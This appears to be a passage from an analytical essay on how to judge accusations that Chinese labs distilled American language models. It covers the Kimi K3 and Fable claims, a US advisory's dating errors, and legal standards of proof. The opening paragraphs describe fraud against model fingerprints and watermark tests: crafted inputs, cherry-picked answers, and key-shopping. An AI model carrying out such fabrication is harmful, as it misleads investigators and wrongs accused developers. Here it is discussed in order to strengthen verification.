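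*FIT-Print* (2025) describes the same fraud in three steps. The accuser creates the inputs, registers them as its model's fingerprint and later uses them to claim someone else's model. Registration normally protects against evidence invented after the accuser has seen the accused model, but it doesn't help here because the inputs also work on models the accuser has never seen. The paper proposes a fingerprint designed to resist such claims.

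Misleading evidence is simpler to produce against a language model. An accuser could ask a rival's model 100,000 questions, find 50 unusual answers that happen to match Claude's, and publish only those. An accuser could misuse a watermark test in a similar way, by trying 1,000 keys on an innocent model and choosing the one that matches best. If the accuser then claimed to have used that key all along, they could report a p-value of 0.001.

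An honest accuser can make the same kind of mistake. A team that expects to find distillation may try several teachers, question sets and thresholds, and remember the combination that appeared to show it. With 14 independent tests at a 5% false-positive rate, an innocent model has about a 51% chance of being flagged by at least one.

### What control models and preregistered tests would add

Control models show how often a model resembles the teacher without having been distilled from it. For a test of Kimi, good controls would be models of similar size and age, trained on web data from the same period by developers with no known history of distilling Claude. If the controls resemble Claude as much as Kimi does, web data is enough to explain the resemblance. The investigator should also include student models deliberately distilled from Claude, some of them on rewritten or mixed text, to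 check that the test can detect distillation. Ideally, the people who score the outputs wouldn't know which model produced them.

There may not be enough suitable controls. If 20 innocent models all test negative, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 14%. At that rate, a positive result in the example above would mean a 39% probability of distillation instead of 64%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 innocent models, all testing negative, and there are far fewer than 300 independently trained models of Kimi's size. Versions of the same model don't count as independent, so testing 40 variants of Qwen would add little.

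It is also hard to know which control models have not learned from the teacher. Rawat and colleagues chose mainly American models for their own distillation experiments, reasoning that legal constraints limit copying between American companies, but they acknowledged that models may already have learned from one another. Watermark tests have an advantage here because a model released before a key came into use cannot have learned from text marked with it, and an investigator can generate as many decoy keys as the test needs.

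Preregistration would deal with most of the selective reporting. Before testing the accused model, the accuser would publish the suspected teacher, the exact version of the accused model, the statistic, the threshold and the controls, and would promise to release the result whatever it was. A neutral party should draw the questions at random from a large pool, because early registration alone would not stop the attack that Liu and Zhang describe. For a watermark, the developer could publish a commitment to the key, a short cryptographic fingerprint that would later show that nobody had swapped it. (Accused companies could do the same for their training data, as a later section explains.)

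The accused model should also stay fixed. A company that hears about a test of its online service can quietly retrain the model or change the name it outputs when asked what it is, so the investigator should save dated outputs before announcing anything. Released weights avoid this problem. Moonshot, for example, can't alter the copies of Kimi that other people have already downloaded, and its own experts could run the same test on those files.

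## Two US government allegations examined: Kimi K3 and the September 2026 advisory

Developers have mostly accused Chinese companies of collecting outputs. In July and September 2026, US officials alleged that particular Chinese models were distilled from particular American ones. Those allegations concern training, which a developer can rarely observe. A government might learn about it from an informant or intercepted messages, which could be better evidence than any account log. But its evidence could also be the same logs, passed on by the developers.

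### What officials said about Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July and claimed that it performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5 (Gordon, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, 2026). On 22 July Michael Kratsios wrote on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models, which let it switch quickly between access methods to avoid detection (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying*, 2026).

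Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. The most informative part of the post is the claim about the platform. Anthropic could see traffic moving from one route to another and might guess that software was directing it, but it could not ordinarily see software running inside Moonshot. Either Kratsios was repeating such a guess or the government had a source closer to Moonshot.

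The administration also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad, according to Chow. Both accusations could be true, but the more computing power Moonshot had, the weaker K3's ability is as evidence that the company relied on Fable.

Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg all made similar claims of intellectual property theft. Agreement among four officials adds little evidence if they all relied on the same briefing. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, thanked Kratsios and called illicit distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage". In the remarks SiliconANGLE quotes, she did not say that Anthropic had found Moonshot using Fable, which the company could have checked in its own logs.

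The White House had no obvious wish to help Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company in February, and officials had recently restricted Fable on security grounds. This makes the accusation slightly more credible, though the government also had its own reasons to discredit a strong Chinese model.

### The watermark claim

Bessent came closest to describing a test. On 21 July, the day before Kratsios's post, he told Fox Business that the administration was "finding watermarks of our U.S. large language models" on many Chinese models. The trade publication MeriTalk also quotes him saying that officials would be "looking at that in the coming days or weeks", so he may have been describing an early result. He did not mention K3 in that remark or say which American developer's watermark he meant.

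If he meant a watermark in Claude's text, the dates are a problem, because Anthropic announced its first known text watermark more than three weeks later. Google is a more likely source, because it has watermarked text from its Gemini app since 2024. But a match with Gemini's watermark would not show whether K3 had learned from Fable.

Bessent may also have used the word loosely, to describe models that call themselves Claude or repeat phrases Claude often uses, which would be much weaker evidence.

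The developer could easily describe a real watermark result without revealing the key. It could state which models it tested, how many outputs it used, and the test's false-positive rate. Without any of these details, the claim adds almost nothing to the case against Moonshot.

### The 15-day defence

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically: "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." He wrote that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, though other sources date K3's launch to 16 July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported the post alongside researchers' complaints that the accusation lacked support. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute and co-founder of the company Snorkel AI, made the same argument seriously, saying that nobody could distil that much data, train a model and release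 it in two weeks.

The defence measures the time available to Moonshot from too late a date. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the episode. Customers must therefore have had access to Fable before 12 June, and anyone who saved its outputs still had them after the withdrawal. If Moonshot collected outputs only on the last day before the withdrawal, it would still have had them for 33 days before K3's launch, and for longer if it collected any earlier.

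Xian and Hancock are right that nobody builds a model of K3's size from scratch in that time. But a developer can add a teacher's outputs after pre-training, when most of the work is already done. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Suppose Moonshot fine-tuned K3 on 4 billion tokens from Fable, about as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. If every token passed through every parameter, which is the worst case, the job would take

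6 × (2.8 × 10¹²) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.7 × 10²² operations.

A thousand chips, each managing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would finish in about two days.

Collecting the data could take longer. Based on Anthropic's total, Moonshot averaged about 250,000 exchanges a day with Claude between May and July. At 500 usable tokens per exchange, the low estimate used earlier, collecting 4 billion tokens would take 32 days. At 25,000 per exchange, it would take less than a day. Moonshot would also have needed time to filter the data and test the resulting model. Fable could therefore have made a modest contribution, even within the 15 days on some assumptions, and fairly easily if collection began before 12 June. The timing is still a good argument against any claim that Fable supplied most of K3's capabilities.

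Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, made an objection that does not depend on dates. Like the Zyphra essay, he argued that distillation matters less now that training relies more on reinforcement learning. If imitation were enough, he said, other developers could easily catch up with K3 by training on its data, and they have not. Even if he is right, Moonshot could still have trained K3 on Fable's outputs, as Kratsios alleged, and gained little from it.

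Shen also reported the objection that using a model's output can't be intellectual property theft because nobody holds copyright in that output. This may be a good answer to Helberg, who called the alleged distillation "a heist", but it doesn't address the charge that Moonshot broke Anthropic's terms, which don't depend on copyright.

None of these replies is a denial by Moonshot that Fable's outputs were in K3's training data. Xian implied in his post that they were not, but he was writing as an employee on social media, and the company had not commented when SiliconANGLE published its article on 23 July. A useful denial would cover outputs collected before 12 June, transcripts bought from resellers, and uses of Fable that leave none of its text in the training data, such as grading K3's answers.

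### Beijing's reply

A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the July claims "entirely unfounded". On 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the US accusations lacked any actual evidence or legal backing, and that American officials had ignored both the "extremely short interval" between the two countries' releases and the world-leading abilities of some Chinese models. The ministry's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) does not mention Fable's availability before 12 June, so its point about the interval has the same weakness as Xian's.

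The ministry's point about evidence was stronger, since Washington had published none. But the ministry then made an equally unsupported accusation of its own. Without naming any company, model or date, it said that, as it understood the matter, many American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research and training.

Some American companies have trained on Chinese models' outputs. Thinking Machines, for example, did so with Kimi K2.5, apparently within the licence. If the ministry meant cases like this, it was accusing American companies of something Moonshot allows. To support its charge of a "double standard", it would need an example of an American company breaking a Chinese developer's terms.

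The ministry also cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had signed a letter urging Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. The letter is evidence that the models are useful, which neither side disputes, but it has no bearing on how Moonshot trained K3.

### What the September advisory offers as evidence

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation against Moonshot and added many more. They wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3, and GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2. For each of the six companies, they listed American models and the abilities they said it had taken from them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) called this detail unusually specific.

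The accusations are more detailed than the support for them. The agencies listed teacher models for DeepSeek and Moonshot but gave no account records, traffic samples, exchange counts or dates for individual teachers. The only footnote in those passages cites DeepSeek's own technical report for a figure on training costs.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the later pages of the advisory, which describe how the companies behaved. Several details, such as MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, match what Anthropic had published in February. Where the agencies were relaying Anthropic's findings, the advisory shouldn't count as a second source.

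The agencies said that StepFun pooled employees' accounts and spread sessions evenly among them. Anthropic and OpenAI had not named StepFun in the allegations described earlier, so the agencies probably had another source, perhaps a different developer or a cloud company. The list of StepFun's teacher models is consistent with the stated period of late 2025 to early 2026, as the most recent, GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025.

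The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese government's role, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". US intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" for probabilities of about 55% to 80%. Alleging awareness is also a much weaker claim than alleging direction. SecureWorld noted that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state coordination and offered government awareness only as an inference.

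They were least cautious in their claims about distillation's effect. They called it the "critical core" of these companies' development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They reported "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" for six companies over nearly two years. Anthropic's counts, published two days later, are far higher, at over 151 million exchanges for Alibaba alone. Whichever count is right, volume is mainly evidence of collection rather than its effect.

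### Teachers that came out after their students

The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train "their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of the twelve existed.

| Teacher on DeepSeek's list | Released | Within the stated period? | First version of V3 or R1 that came out afterwards |
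|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Original V3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Original V3 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | Yes | V3-0324, a month later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | Yes | R1-0528, in May |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | Yes | R1-0528, six days later |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Borderline | V3.1, in August |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | No | V3.1, 16 days later |
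| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | No | V3.1, 14 days later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | No | V3.2, in December |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not the names of OpenAI products. The agencies may have meant GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, both from April 2025. "GPT-4 Mini" could also mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024.

The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek kept both names through several updates. That reading rescues most of the list. It doesn't rescue the stated period, because nobody could have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025. It also fits badly with the agencies' description of R1 as "released in early 2025", which is the original model. (For GPT-5 and V3.1, the gap between releases is two weeks, so anyone who accepts the 15-day defence for K3 should have similar doubts here.)

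MiniMax's entry has the same fault. The agencies said that the company distilled Gemini 3 Pro, among others, to improve its M2 model. But MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so only a later update to M2 could have used it.

The most likely explanation is careless editing. Someone may have merged several years of reports about a company into one list, then added the names of its best-known models. That would not weaken the evidence of collection, but it would mean that the agencies had not traced each teacher model to a student model, although the wording implies that they had.

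The errors matter most for the original R1, which started the dispute. Of the twelve teachers listed, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini could have contributed to it. OpenAI's o1 is not on the list, although the unusual-character test described earlier pointed to it. If the agencies had evidence that DeepSeek trained R1 on o1's reasoning, it is strange that they left o1 out.

#### The $5.6 million figure

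The dates also weaken the agencies' argument about cost. The agencies called DeepSeek's publicly quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, saying it leaves out data acquired through distillation. That figure comes from the V3 technical report of December 2024, so any such data would have had to come from models available by then.

At the list price of the time, $10 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens of GPT-4o's output would have cost DeepSeek about $40,000, less than 1% of the published $5.6 million. DeepSeek would have had to buy 560 billion tokens to double the published figure. Distilling would have saved DeepSeek the research behind GPT-4o, and the price of the data would not have reflected that saving.

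The figure is still a poor measure of what V3 cost to develop. DeepSeek stated in the same technical report that the figure covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. People who quoted it as the full cost were therefore wrong, whether or not DeepSeek distilled anything.

### An open model on Moonshot's list

The agencies list GPT-oss-20b among the models they say Moonshot distilled in a "malicious" campaign, although OpenAI released that model's weights in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The licence lets anyone run, change and redistribute the model, including for profit, and does not forbid training other models on its outputs. In its short usage policy for the model, OpenAI asks users to obey the law. If Moonshot distilled GPT-oss-20b on its own servers, it needed no OpenAI account and broke none of OpenAI's rules.

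The entry also does not make clear where the list came from. OpenAI has no record of what people do with downloaded weights. The agencies might have got their information from someone inside Moonshot or from a public paper. The list might also have come from the logs of a cloud platform or aggregator, which would show every model an account had requested, including open ones that the platform hosted. Such logs would show that the account had used a model, but not that it had done so for training.

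Two other entries suggest that nobody checked the list closely. It includes GPT-3, although OpenAI retired its original GPT-3 models in January 2024, well before mid-2025, when the agencies said Moonshot's campaign began. It also lists one image generator twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and by its nickname, "Nano Banana". An image generator would be an odd choice of teacher model for software engineering or mathematics, two of the abilities the agencies said Moonshot was after.

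### Fable in Anthropic's own report

Anthropic published its September report two days after the advisory. Because Anthropic has the logs for Fable, its report is the best public check on the claim about K3, and it gives that claim little support.

Anthropic wrote that the distillation campaigns it had attributed since February targeted its Opus-class models, the tier below Fable. It also said that only one case in the report, a distillation case it did not identify, involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models. The only laboratory it described as trying to use Fable was Zhipu, which gave up because of the safeguards. If Zhipu's was the unidentified case, Moonshot's did not involve Fable.

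Moonshot could be the exception instead. Anthropic said that "the vast majority" of the almost 300,000 customer requests that Moonshot forwarded over ten days went to Opus. If 5% went to other models, that would be about 15,000 requests, some of which might have gone to Fable. But Anthropic did not name K3. It wrote only that Moonshot used the exchanges "to train its models", although it named the three Qwen versions that it said Alibaba had produced with Claude's help.

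Anthropic's silence should lower a reader's confidence that Fable data trained K3, but how much depends on how likely Anthropic was to publish such a finding. If a reader thought after the advisory that there was a 60% chance the claim was true, and a 70% chance that Anthropic would have said so if it were, the silence would lower the 60% to about 31%. If there were only a 40% chance that Anthropic would have said so, perhaps because the government had asked it to protect a source, the 60% would fall only to about 47%.

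The advisory could also be right for reasons that Anthropic can't see. Moonshot might have bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Fable, or used a stolen API key that Anthropic never connected to Moonshot. In either case the evidence would have to come from a source other than Anthropic, and the agencies have not named one.

On Z.AI, the agencies' account matches Anthropic's more closely, though Anthropic may well have supplied their information. The agencies said that Z.AI had distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, and Anthropic described a campaign by the company against Opus 4.8 in June. On Alibaba, the two accounts cover different periods. The agencies wrote about late 2025, while Anthropic counted exchanges with Opus 4.6 and 4.7 from May to July 2026, so the advisory does not confirm Anthropic's figure of 151 million.

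### What the public record supports

The table applies the five claims to both allegations.

| Claim | Fable and K3 | The advisory's six companies |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Moderately supported for Claude in general. Official statements only for Fable | Moderately supported for five companies, which Anthropic also accused. For StepFun, the advisory alone |
| Attribution | Moderately supported for Moonshot's use of Claude, not for its use of Fable | As for collection, but partly from the same records |
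| Authorisation | A breach if Moonshot used Fable, because Anthropic bars Chinese companies | A breach for Claude, if the companies used it. Unfounded for GPT-oss-20b used under its licence |
| Training | Asserted without published evidence | Asserted without published evidence, and impossible as written for some pairs |
| Effect | No published evidence, and the timing makes a very large effect unlikely | Inferred from scale |

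The replies to the advisory do not change these judgements. Lyngaas reports in *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* that the embassy called the American "hyping" of distillation a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, and that the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged Washington not to make "unfounded accusations". None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment, though any of them could have pointed out the impossible dates without revealing anything about its own training.

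OpenAI's announcement of 30 September strengthened the general case against Moonshot but offers little support for the claim about K3, because it concerned OpenAI's models and the requests that OpenAI counted came after Moonshot had launched K3.

By early December, nobody appears to have published a corrected advisory or a test of K3 for Fable's influence. Anthropic could run such a test, since it has Fable's full reasoning and Moonshot has released K3's weights. After the advisory came out, Bessent wrote that for covert distillation amounting to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

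## How much proof each consequence requires

Sanctions of the kind Bessent threatened would do an innocent company far more harm than a closed account would, so officials should need better evidence before imposing them. How much better depends on two costs. Call H the harm done by acting against an innocent company, and D the harm that acting prevents when the company is guilty. On average, acting does more good than harm if the probability of guilt is above

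H / (H + D)

Suppose a wrongful ban does 1 unit of harm to an honest customer, while a justified ban prevents 4 units of harm to the developer. The developer should close the accounts if the probability of guilt is above 20%. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%, roughly the standard in civil courts. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Weighing the harm of a wrongful ban ten times as heavily as the harm a justified ban prevents gives a threshold of about 91%. Nobody can measure either harm precisely for a company like Moonshot, but the threshold should rise with the harm a wrongful ban would do and fall with the harm a justified ban would prevent.

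The table gives the standards that apply in the United States today.

| Consequence | Who decides | Standard of proof | Harm if mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning accounts | The developer | None beyond its own terms | An honest customer loses access |
| Warning other developers | The developer | None, though antitrust and defamation law apply | Several services may shut out the same customer |
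| Naming a company in public | The developer or an official | None before publication | Lost customers, investors and partners |
| Winning a civil suit | A judge or jury | More likely than not | Damages, or an order to stop selling a product |
| Entity List | A committee of officials | "Reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts | Loss of American chips and other technology |
| Blocking sanctions | The President and the Treasury or State Department | In practice, reason to believe | Frozen assets and no dealings with Americans |
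| Criminal conviction | A jury | Beyond reasonable doubt | Prison or heavy fines |

These consequences also require proof of different parts of an allegation. Naming a company requires attribution, but a ban does not. Almost none of these consequences legally requires proof that distillation improved the model, although the size of any damages and much of the argument for sanctions depend on whether it did.

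### Bans and warnings

Developers' terms generally let them suspend an account on suspicion, without outside approval. This is reasonable because an honest customer can appeal and get the account back. Such defences may still be very effective. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. An unnamed person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. If that is right, American developers slowed a competitor without having to prove anything about it.

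A warning to other developers can spread a mistake. If Anthropic wrongly told OpenAI and Google that a university's accounts belonged to Moonshot, the university might lose access to three services at once. Competitors who agree to shut out a customer also risk an antitrust claim. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cited a Bloomberg report that in April developers were sharing little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. The article argued that sharing narrow technical details, such as the signatures of fraudulent account networks, would probably be lawful. A warning limited to such details needs less proof than one that names a culprit, because each recipient can search its own logs and reach its own conclusion.

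### Naming a company

US law has no general rule requiring a developer to publish its evidence when it publicly accuses another company. The main legal check is a defamation suit by the accused company. A court would probably treat a large company in the middle of a public controversy as a public figure. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the accuser knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it, and proof of carelessness alone would not be enough.

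Defamation law gives accusers some reason to disclose their evidence. US courts generally protect an opinion if the speaker states the true facts behind it, but they may treat an opinion that hints at undisclosed facts as a factual claim. Anthropic would therefore be safer writing "these 300 accounts used the names of ten Moonshot staff, and we think Moonshot ran them" than "our confidential analysis shows that Moonshot ran them".

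Unfair-competition law can also apply, since the accuser and the accused usually sell rival products. Under the Lanham Act, a US company can sue a competitor over false statements of fact in advertising or promotion, though a developer would argue that a security report is neither. German law is much stricter. A business that makes damaging factual claims about a competitor generally bears the burden of proving them.

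An accused company has less recourse against officials. Federal law bars libel claims for damages against the US government, so Moonshot could not have recovered anything from it for Kratsios's post about Kimi K3, even if the post was wrong.

None of the accused companies appears to have sued an accuser. A suit would let Alibaba demand Anthropic's logs, but it would also let Anthropic demand Alibaba's training records to prove the accusation. An innocent company might welcome that exchange, so the absence of suits is evidence of guilt, but only weak evidence. Public figures are unlikely to win such suits, and China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give foreign courts data stored in China without official approval.

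### What "high confidence" means

Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in its February attributions. US intelligence agencies define how they use that phrase in a 2015 standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts must distinguish how likely something is from how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. Their confidence depends on the quantity and quality of their sources, their reasoning and their knowledge of the subject. For example, an analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The directive forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence, because readers easily confuse them.

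A 2018 guide to cyber attribution from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence defined three levels of confidence. High confidence meant that the evidence was beyond a reasonable doubt, with no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence meant that the evidence was clear and convincing. Low confidence meant that more than half of the evidence supported one conclusion but significant gaps remained.

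Agencies that share definitions can still differ in how confident they are in the same judgement. In January 2017 the CIA and FBI had high confidence that the Russian government had tried to improve Donald Trump's chances of election, while the NSA had only moderate confidence.

Anthropic is not bound by these standards and did not define its phrase. Under the 2018 guide's definition, the phrase would mean that Anthropic had ruled out every reasonable alternative for all three companies, including a reseller with many customers and an employee acting alone. If Anthropic meant only that its analysts felt sure, the phrase adds little to the evidence Anthropic described.

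Claims about distillation also became more confident as different speakers repeated them. OpenAI wrote in its February letter that it had seen evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts" by DeepSeek to distil American models, as quoted by Defense One (2026). In the April memo, Kratsios wrote that the government had "information indicating" that foreign campaigns were under way. On X he wrote that it "has evidence" of them, according to MeriTalk. By November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) stated as a finding of its joint investigation with the House's select committee on China that much of China's apparent AI progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models".

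The committees received classified briefings and may have seen better evidence than the public has, but no public measurement supports their finding.

### How governments accuse each other of cyberattacks

Governments have argued for years about how much evidence should accompany a public accusation of hacking. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans and Chinese, agreed that accusations of wrongful acts brought against states "should be substantiated", and a later group repeated this in 2021. The norm is voluntary and nobody enforces it. Because it concerns accusations against states, it applies most directly to the advisory's claim that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", and much less to claims about the companies Moonshot or MiniMax.

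The United States and Britain have taken the position that international law does not oblige a government to reveal the evidence behind an attribution. Kristen Eichensehr, a law professor, argued in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020) that it should. Under her proposal, states that publicly attribute cyberattacks would have to give enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate their claims. This standard is lower than courtroom proof and does not require an accuser to publish everything, but a capable outsider must be able to find out if the accusation is wrong.

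A private company has met roughly this standard before. When the security firm Mandiant accused a Chinese military unit of hacking in 2013, it released more than 3,000 technical indicators, including domain names, that other defenders could look for in their own networks. By contrast, the FBI published little evidence when it blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, and many security researchers doubted its conclusion. In 2018, prosecutors set out a detailed case in a 179-page criminal complaint.

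Accusations of distillation are harder for outsiders to check than accusations of hacking. A hacker leaves malicious software on the victims' machines, where several security firms may find it, but the logs of a distillation campaign may exist only at the teacher model's developer and the proxy service. An accuser would therefore have to publish more evidence to give outsiders the same chance of checking. Other developers and cloud companies could search their own logs for any account details the accuser shared, but the public would need dated samples or an outside examiner.

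### What a lawsuit would have to prove

A US civil suit begins with a complaint. A judge deciding whether to let the suit proceed assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, but those facts must make the claim plausible. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the Supreme Court held that facts "merely consistent with" a defendant's liability are not enough. By that test, OpenAI's public statement that the July activity was "consistent with adversarial distillation" would not be enough on its own, although OpenAI could presumably put more in a complaint. If the claim is based on fraud, the complaint must also give details such as who said what and when.

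Once a case proceeds, each side can demand relevant records from the other, and a judge can restrict who sees the confidential ones. The claimant wins if its case is more likely true than not. Courts normally apply that standard to each element separately, which can favour claimants. If three independent elements are each 60% likely on the evidence, the claimant can win even though the chance that all three are true is about 22%.

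If a foreign defendant does not appear, the court can enter a default judgment, which treats the well-pleaded facts as admitted. A default judgment against Moonshot would not be evidence that it trained on Claude's outputs, because nobody would have tested the claim.

No American developer appears to have sued any of the accused Chinese companies over distillation. The closest precedents involve other kinds of copying, and they conflict on whether the law protects a model's outputs at all.

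#### Contract

The developer must show that the defendant agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss. Evidence of access is enough to prove breach of a regional ban, but proving breach of a ban on training competing models takes evidence of training, or at least of an intent to train. If a reseller opened the accounts, the developer must also explain why the reseller's agreement binds the laboratory that bought from it.

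Federal copyright law can defeat a contract claim over copying. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a claim by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collects web data. The judge reasoned that X could not use its terms to control the copying of posts in which its users held the copyright. A distiller could make the same argument about a model's outputs. The developer could respond by citing *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which an appeals court enforced a software licence that restricted the use of uncopyrightable telephone listings.

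The American developers have also faced similar claims. In 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that it had scraped users' posts in breach of Reddit's terms. Reddit's evidence included server logs that it said recorded more than 100,000 visits by Anthropic's bots. Anthropic disputed the claims. Like an AI developer suing over outputs, Reddit was trying to protect text that it mostly did not own.

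#### Copyright

The developer has to prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected expression. Both are difficult to prove for a model's outputs. A federal appeals court held in March 2025 that a work needs a human author, and the US Copyright Office concluded the same year that prompts alone generally do not make a user the author of the response. Even if an output qualifies, OpenAI and Anthropic assign their own rights in outputs to the customer under their standard terms. Copyright also doesn't cover the facts, ideas and methods in a text, which make up much of what a student model learns.

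The position is different when people wrote the training material. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware ruled that Ross Intelligence had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright by using its legal summaries, which human editors had written, to build a competing research tool. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, called questions about who owns the data in AI systems "fraught". These questions are awkward for companies that trained on other people's writing and now object to others training on theirs.

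#### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The claimant must also show that the defendant acquired, used or disclosed it improperly. A model's ordinary answers are poor candidates for trade secrets because the developer sells them to millions of people. Hidden reasoning traces are much better candidates because developers work to conceal them.

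The parties would next dispute how the defendant got the information. US law allows reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as improper, so a company would have a good defence if it studied a model's answers from an honest account, but a weaker one if it used false identities to extract hidden traces. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that collecting millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. That reasoning helps developers, but Just Security calls it a "novel question" whether systematically extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets.

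A trade-secret claimant that can prove the defendant acquired the traces improperly does not also have to prove that the defendant trained on them. This could help OpenAI, which says it observed the extraction but has described no evidence of later training.

#### Computer access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their authorised access by using information for a forbidden purpose if they were allowed to obtain it. A start-up that pays for an account in its own name and distils the outputs has therefore probably broken a contract but not violated the Act.

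A stolen API key is a much clearer case, and false names and repeated bans fall between the two. An appeals court held in 2016 that the company Power Ventures had acted without authorisation by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked it. A developer could argue that a laboratory which opens new accounts after each ban is doing the same thing, but it would first have to show that the same laboratory was behind the banned accounts and the new ones. A private claimant generally also needs at least $5,000 in qualifying losses, and the cost of the investigation might be enough to meet that threshold.

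### Criminal charges

Prosecutors can charge someone once a grand jury finds probable cause, but under Justice Department policy they should also expect to have enough admissible evidence to obtain a conviction. A conviction requires a unanimous jury to find every element of the crime proved beyond reasonable doubt.

Evidence good enough to ban 5,000 accounts may be almost useless in a criminal prosecution. Prosecutors must prove what a particular defendant did and intended, and shared payment cards rarely establish either. For economic espionage, the most serious trade-secret charge, they must also prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The advisory's phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" doesn't establish that, because the government could have known about a campaign whose operators were acting purely for profit.

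Theft of documents is easier to prosecute than distillation. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage after prosecutors showed that he had uploaded confidential files on AI computing to his personal account. The jury could compare those files with Google's. In a distillation case, prosecutors might have logs of the model's outputs but no access to the defendant's training data.

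Suspects in China are also unlikely to face an American court. Prosecutors would still have to set out their allegations in detail in an indictment, as they did in the Sony case, but defendants could not challenge those allegations at trial without appearing.

### The Entity List and sanctions

The standard for the Entity List is much lower. The Commerce Department's rule for listings, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company has been, is, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. Just Security calls this standard "relatively low" and says the published record on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax appears to meet it.

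In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court used the phrase "specific and articulable facts" to describe what a police officer needs in order to stop someone briefly in the street, but a listing can last for years.

The rule gives five examples of relevant conduct, including support for terrorism and obstruction of American inspectors. Distillation is not among them, but the examples are illustrative, so officials could list a company for it. They would not have to prove that the company had trained a model on the outputs, or even that it had already done anything wrong. In November the department listed Singapore-based Megaspeed and six others over a "significant risk" that they would be involved in diverting advanced chips. As Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) pointed out, the department did not say in its rule that any diversion had occurred.

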